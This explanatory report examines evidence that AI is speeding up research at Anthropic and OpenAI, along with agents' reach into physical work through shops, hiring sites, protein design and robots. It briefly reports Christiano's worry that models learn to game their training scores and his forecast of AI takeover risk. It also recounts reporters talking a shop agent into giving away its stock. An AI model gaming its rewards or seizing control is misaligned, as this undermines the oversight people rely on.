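Anthropic's figure of 1.7 is the easiest to reconcile with METR's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Because outsiders can't test these models, the most recent and most important part of the trend is the hardest to check.

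METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributes. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is large, since ten years of progress at the old pace would take about seven years at 1.4 times that pace and just over five at 1.9 times.

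dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph without its trend lines. The data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction matters for a forecast, because a company gets the jump from a larger model only once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to progress every month. METR's evidence does count against a jump with no change of slope at all.

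The best sceptical explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that began in 2024. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025, when they showed one of about the same size. So each company may have doubled its pace once, for the same reason, with Anthropic about a year behind.

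This fits the public scores well. It also explains why the industry as a whole isn't now moving at four times its original pace, as it would be after two separate doublings of the frontier's pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated and attributed the change to reasoning models.

METR accepts part of this explanation. Its list of ways it could be wrong, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The list also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. If they keep rising, the sceptical explanation becomes much less convincing, because the growth rate of a company that was only catching up should level off.

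Naam mentions a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their result is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and chips for experiments, but it makes the 80% attributed to AI look less certain.

Any claim that AI is improving "1.9 times as fast" also requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has them. A rise from 150 to 155 on an index might be a much bigger improvement than a rise from 140 to 145, or a much smaller one. A constant pace could therefore look like acceleration, or acceleration like a constant pace. Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching their maximum scores, which makes the newest models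 harder to compare.

The combined evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic very likely, but it is much weaker on how large that acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

### Why individual gains look so much larger

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported far higher numbers in informal polls. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't fully carry over to the company.

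In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how eight times as much code would affect research productivity. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that productivity per researcher more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him.

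An eightfold increase in code can produce a smaller increase in research output. In one common economic formula, total output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output, because the cube root of eight is two. If coding is half the work, output rises 2.8-fold.

The result depends on the extra code being useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap between coding activity and software releases. To fit that gap, the same formula needs an exponent of about a quarter, which would turn Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into a gain of about 1.7 times. The company as a whole may speed up by less, because even a researcher who produces twice as much has to wait for experiments to run.

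### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

METR's assessment measures the speed of a whole company, while OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete individual tasks. It began publishing these figures in September and updated them on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

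The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would complete both only about 20% of the time. A person would have to finish or redo the work in the other 80% of cases, which helps explain why companies use agents mainly as assistants.

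These are real tasks, so they are better evidence about research than benchmarks are. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, which can distort the trend. The figures understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and assign more of those.

Naam used the same data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than projected from benchmark trends.

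The longer tasks look more encouraging for OpenAI. If we convert the rise from 23% to 46% into a change in time horizon, using METR's curve with the steepness that fits Mythos Preview, the horizon at 50% success would have grown almost threefold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. That rate is close to the recent benchmark trend, but the horizon started from a much lower level. So the gap that Naam describes may be widening for the reliable completion of short tasks but not for tasks of a few hours.

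OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the weekend it published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of faster progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### Better algorithms or more chips

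The idea of a software-only explosion depends on how much of AI progress comes from better methods. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

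This agrees with METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also changes some of the arithmetic in the forecasts. Davidson and Houlden assumed that better software accounts for half of recent progress. If it accounts for three-quarters, their eightfold speed-up in software would bring six years of progress, rather than four, in one year.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company uses chips to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Anthropic could train a leading model fairly cheaply after spending a great deal on the experiments that showed how. Kaplan's account is good evidence that better algorithms matter, but not that agents could keep finding them with a fixed number of chips.

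### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September 2026, two months before METR published, Naam argued that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Weaker feedback can still speed up research, but the speedup fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

METR's figures allow a rough check of that claim. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Compare that with what happened at Anthropic:

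1. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year.
2. AI now makes Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, if METR's guess about its share is right.
3. Suppose AI made no difference a year ago. Then 29 points raised the speed 1.7-fold, or by about 1.8% per point.
4. The requirement is 15%, so the loop is about eight times too weak.

That is within Naam's range. The calculation is crude because Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch's, and because AI's contribution probably grew fastest in recent months. If the whole gain came in the last six months, each point added nearly 4%, and the loop would need to be about four times stronger.

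Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate for recent models was far higher, at 9%. Part of the difference may be that researchers can become much more productive before the company's overall pace changes, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

METR's finding doesn't refute Naam, since a company can double its pace with a loop that would still fade on its own. But the finding makes his argument less reassuring about the future, because the loop's strength can change.

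If AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI does about 40% of the work. Raising that share to 50% would increase the speed-up only to twofold, while raising it from 80% to 90% would increase it from fivefold to tenfold. The same ten-point rise therefore brings a much larger gain when AI already does most of the work, until the shortage of chips becomes the limit. A loop that is five times too weak at 40% could therefore become strong enough later, and how soon depends mostly on the tasks that agents now do worst.

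### Forecasts since the assessment

The assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But people who now say that AI will "take off" soon are often forecasting different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads research inside Anthropic | Mid-2027 |
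| Benjamin Todd | AI research is nearly fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Full recursive self-improvement | Perhaps within a year, by a "naive extrapolation" |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | A "high risk" within three years |

Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on research. This is a reasonable way to forecast when no better model exists, but it assumes that agents will learn to do the hard parts of research as steadily as they learned the easier parts. Mowshowitz himself says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

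Christiano made this forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Forbes Australia reported. It is about control rather than speed. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the scoring. AI systems could take control from people without first doubling world output, so we can't infer from his forecast whether he now expects a fast takeoff by his own 2018 definition.

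The AI Futures Project is harder to classify. Naam reports that its leaders still project a singularity fairly soon in their latest updates. Mowshowitz calculates that a twofold speed-up has come several months earlier than the group's original scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted. But the scenario was far too optimistic about agents' abilities. It predicted that by about now they would complete software tasks that take a person months, and Naam finds that it overestimates the length of real research tasks they can handle by a factor of more than 100.

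Both comparisons can be right. Agents that reliably finish only short tasks have apparently sped up a company whose skilled staff can give them work, check it and start again. That weakens the assumption that research can't accelerate until agents can handle very long projects. But the speed-up still depends on those staff, and Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that agents will replace them as soon as Todd expects.

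### Why a doubled pace is not yet a fast takeoff

At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make ten years' worth of progress in five. A takeoff in Bostrom's sense starts only when AI reaches roughly human-level intelligence. The agents complete fewer than half of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon, so they haven't matched human researchers. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, but people still lead the research at Anthropic.

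Christiano's test requires world output to double within a year, and progress on one company's benchmarks can't show that. Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%. AI may already have reached 20%, but the speed of takeoff depends on when it reaches 100%. The current pace is also slower than the mildest case in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, in which three years of progress happened in one.

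According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, forecasters worry most about many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months. Anthropic's pace would have to rise much further to reach that. At twice its old rate, the company would make six years of progress in three years. If the rate then doubled each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, it would make 14 years of progress in the same period.

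A further rise in the pace would therefore be the clearest sign of a takeoff beginning. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index gains about seven points a quarter. Four more quarters at that pace would suggest that the company had sped up once, as nostalgebraist thinks. Quarterly gains of seven, nine, 12 and 16 points would suggest a loop that was getting stronger. Epoch AI's method is a good way to tell the two apart with noisy data. It fits several curves to past results and checks which best predicts results not used to fit them.

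Researchers would also have to show that AI caused the rise. A company could give some randomly chosen teams its newest agents and others last year's, with the same number of chips for experiments, and compare what they achieved over several months. Surveys and counts of code can't replace that test. In OpenAI's figures, the most informative change would be a large improvement in the kinds of work agents do worst, because that work still needs people.

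Revenue could provide a check outside the laboratory, but total revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout, Anthropic grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

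The same thing can happen with benchmark scores when a fast-moving company overtakes a slower one, so the measurements need to cover each company separately as well as the industry. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. An analysis that included quarterly scores, spending on experiments and the share of work that agents finish alone would let outsiders test METR's conclusion for the first time.

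## How far agents can act in the physical world

Anthropic can double the pace of its research without any physical work, but raising the world's output of food, medicine or machinery requires it. Agents have no hands, but they can ask people to do the work, send designs to a laboratory or operate a robot. Some of these jobs take minutes, and others take years no matter who directs them.

### A shop run through its staff

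Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test of the first route. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was instructed to email Andon Labs when the shop needed restocking. Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free.

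The restocking went fairly smoothly, but Claudius lost money through its own decisions. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

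Anthropic had made the physical side unusually easy. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius, and the email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The first phase therefore tested whether an agent could manage a shop with labour and supplies already provided, not whether it could find them.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer Claude models and also had machines in New York and London. The business now rarely had a week in which it lost money. Claudius had gained a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was simply requiring it to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

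Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

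It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of tricking the shopkeeper. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who were less tired of such tricks, talked their machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase.

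Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. An agent called Luna managed it, with $100,000 to spend. Luna found contractors to fit out the premises, advertised for staff and interviewed them (Spider's Web, *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa*, 2026, citing The New York Times). It hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour to open the shop, arrange the stock and watch for thieves. Fortune (2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent hired a barista for a café in much the same way, also interviewing by phone.

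An agent can find people to do physical work and persuade them to take the job, but it has been much worse at managing them. Mistakes in Luna's rota closed the shop for several days. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended firing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

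By September Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. The rent is $7,500 a month, and two full-time clerks at those wages would cost about another $8,000. Either sales covered roughly half of these bills, or Andon Labs paid some of them from another account, in which case the full loss would be larger.

One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. When Luna, the AI manager, sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request and stayed to watch the sales floor. Luna also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

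Andon Market is a single shop with odd stock, and Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026. A stronger model would probably remember its own attendance policy, but it would still need the clerks. An agent that hires two people doesn't enlarge the workforce, so it raises economic output only if they achieve more under its direction than they would have in another job, or if automation elsewhere had left them without one.

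### Agents that hire strangers

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can search the site's list of workers, post a job and pay once the worker proves the job is done.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February they found 303 public listings, about one for every 1,800 workers. Programs had posted 99 of these, and people using the website had posted the rest. Only 14 of the 303 required someone to be in a particular place.

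Very little work seems to have followed. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of them had no worker on record. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers in total, since one listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. Mehta and Deshkumar give the share of places filled as about 2.4% in one passage and 0.8% in another. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for jobs on the site and earned nothing. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) mentions a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco that reportedly went undone for days.

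The site had grown by the end of May, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 980 of its listings and one from a rival for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other listings that didn't ask anyone to do anything, and 48.5% of the remaining 779 required physical action. Of those 779, 676 were labelled on the site as coming from humans and only 72 as coming from agents or bots, and the 72 came from 20 account names. Two competing sites were almost empty.

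These labels are unreliable. In February all 99 listings that programs had posted were labelled "human", so the May figures may greatly undercount agents. But a person can also think of a job and have a program post it. In October the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

The jobs Pérez Colomé could trace were small. An artist in Budapest paid $70 to have someone stand in a square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall and filming it. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, four registered workers told El País that no AI had ever hired them, and one of them had built up a balance of three dollars.

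By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. That number is better evidence of people's curiosity than of how much agents can do in the physical world. The market lacks agents with money to spend and an errand worth paying for. This could change quickly if businesses start giving agents budgets, because the workers have already registered and the software for hiring them exists.

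Human help is more useful when a company organises it. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report, describes three firms whose AI assistants pass a task to a person when the software can't do it reliably. At one, Dazzle, a customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The AI confused the two and began working out whether the tabletop would fit the window, until a human worker noticed. Another, Wajo, uses people to make phone calls. People at these firms supply judgement as well as physical labour, so a better model could take over some of their work without any progress in robotics.

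### Designs that a laboratory has to test

Agents have made faster progress in biology, where a good design can be very valuable before anyone manufactures it in bulk. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised biology models helped GPT-6.2 supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

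One success in nine can be enough, because a laboratory can test many designs together. If each had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success 90% of the time. Real batches are less dependable, because some targets are harder than others and similar designs tend to fail together. A protein that binds is only a starting point for a drug, since it might be unstable in the body or bind to other things as well.

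The time saved in design could be large, since Anthropic says that designing such a protein from scratch has historically taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. But a laboratory still has to make the protein and measure whether it sticks to its target. OpenAI found this step hard to avoid in 2025, when it built a specialised protein model with the company Retro Biosciences. In its account of that work, OpenAI warned that tests done only on a computer are "often of limited value" because nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein. Similarly, nobody has yet shown in a laboratory what the DNA pattern found by Anthropic's 950 agents does.

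A model can also take part in the experiments themselves. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had done so for the first time in a way that could give AI a bigger role in science. It added that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

The delay depends on how long one round takes, from a design to a result that the model can use for the next design. If a laboratory needs two weeks to make and test a batch, it can complete 26 rounds a year, whether the model spends an hour or a second on each new set of designs. Machines that handle the liquids day and night might cut the round to one week, doubling the number of rounds, but they can't make cells grow faster. The machines could also test a thousand designs in each round instead of 20. Larger batches help most when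 the model has many guesses to try and needs only one to work. When each design has to build on the last result, shorter rounds help more.

### Robots

With robots, agents would not have to find people willing to act for them. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested how well Claude could use a commercially available robot dog. In August 2025, Anthropic had asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to make the robot fetch a beach ball, with only one team allowed to use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate the robot without people because it got stuck trying to connect to it.

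Less than a year later Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the job alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. Claude averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

| | Time for the four tasks | Lines of code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
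| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The tasks included connecting to the camera, reading the distance sensor and writing a program to recognise the ball. These are mostly programming jobs. The people spent much of their time choosing between ways of connecting to the sensors, while Claude found a good one almost immediately. But the robot walks no faster once the connection works. The result is good evidence that agents can put a new machine to use in minutes, but not that they make physical work twenty times faster.

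Claude failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and line it up, but it controlled the robot poorly when trying to knock the ball home. Doing this well requires seeing where the ball went, working out how the last push caused the error and correcting the next one, all within moments. People managed it with a hand-held controller after some practice. The human teams' programs for fetching the ball automatically also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

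They also point out that none of the tasks involved the lowest level of control, which turns an instruction such as "walk forward" into movements of the motors. The manufacturer had already solved that. The language models that wrote a steering controller for a tractor worked closer to this level, but steering is a narrow problem that could be reduced to 253 numbers, which would be much harder to do for a task like picking up a wet plate.

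Robot makers lack data for that kind of skill. Language models learned to write from text that was already online, but the internet has no comparable record of how hands move. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that a staffing app now pays people to wear a camera while they work. Companies can collect data faster by paying more people, so the shortage may not last. But a video of someone washing dishes doesn't show how hard they grip, and a robot with different hands has to learn the grip for itself.

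Even robots that had mastered the plate would matter to the economy only in large numbers. A new version of Claude can run on thousands of chips on the day of its release, but someone has to build, deliver and repair every robot. For the same reason, Binder expects a shortage of robots and of the machines that make them to hold back an industrial explosion at the start.

### Drug trials and chip factories

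Some physical processes are slow even with expert staff and plenty of money. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company asks for approval. Insilico found the drug with the help of AI and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 at the earliest.

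A better model could have found rentosertib sooner, and agents might help recruit patients or prepare the paperwork. But doctors still have to monitor patients' lungs, which change only as fast as the disease progresses. So a drug that an AI invents tomorrow probably won't add much to anyone's health or to world output before the 2030s, unless regulators accept shorter trials.

The supply of AI chips is also physical, but it changes much faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that pace held for the three to four years before patients could buy rentosertib, the computing power sold each quarter would grow between 16-fold and 40-fold.

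The nine-month doubling time for computing power is a poor guide to how fast the whole physical economy could grow. Part of the growth in computing power comes from better chip designs rather than more chips. Chip makers can also draw materials, electricity and skilled workers from much larger industries. If every industry tried to double in nine months, they could not all take these resources from one another.

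Growth in the stock of chips matters more for the argument about software. Models of a software explosion hold that stock fixed, but an AI company can expect to buy many more chips during any takeoff that lasts a year or longer. If the takeoff lasted a month, the company would have almost exactly the chips it had at the start.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Who or what does the physical work | Delay | Main limit so far |
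|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a shop | Clerks whom Andon Labs employs | Minutes, if a clerk is there and agrees | The agent's memory and judgement |
| Hiring strangers online | Anyone who accepts the job | Hours to days, if anyone does it | Few agents with money and a useful errand |
| Designing proteins | A laboratory | Often weeks for each round | Making and testing each design |
| Operating a robot | The robot, once a person has plugged it in | Minutes to set up | Fine control, and the number of robots |
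| Developing a drug | Doctors and patients | Three to four years for rentosertib's last stage | Watching what happens to patients |
| Adding chips | Factories and their workers | About nine months to double quarterly sales | Manufacturing capacity |

In the first two rows, people were waiting for the agents, so better agents could make rapid progress there until they ran short of people to hire. In the drug trial, better agents would hardly change the delay. Laboratories and robots are in between, because agents already do the computer work in minutes and then wait for equipment, but companies can build more of it.

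That pattern is evidence against a forecast that agents will transform the physical world within days, but it is weaker evidence for a forecast of several decades. Of these cases, only the drug trial takes years because of biology, and the shops and errands failed mostly for reasons that a better model could fix.

### Testing agents against human managers

Andon Market can't show whether Luna is a bad manager or the shop was a bad idea, because nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge. A better experiment would be to open 20 small shops with the same budget and wages, put agents in charge of a randomly chosen half and experienced people in charge of the rest, and compare their profits after a year. At Andon Market's prices this would cost about $6 million, which is little for a leading AI company. The researchers would also need to count how often people rescued an agent from a mistake,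 since a shop run by an agent might make money only because its clerks ignored the agent.

Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving agents and people the same budget and the same list of several hundred errands, such as getting a parcel across a city or having a broken window replaced. They would record how many errands each group completed and how long each errand took. If both groups took about two days to get a window replaced, the delay would come mostly from the glazier, and a smarter agent wouldn't help much. If people took two days and agents took two weeks, the agents would be causing most of the delay, and the next model could reduce it.

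The most useful figures for robots would be how many are working for paying customers and how many hours they work before a person has to step in. A polished video can leave out both. If forecasters who expect an industrial explosion are right, the doubling time for chips or robots should also begin to fall as agents take over more of the design and management. The doubling time for chip sales has lengthened since 2023, so a fall from nine months to six, and then to three, would be a striking change.
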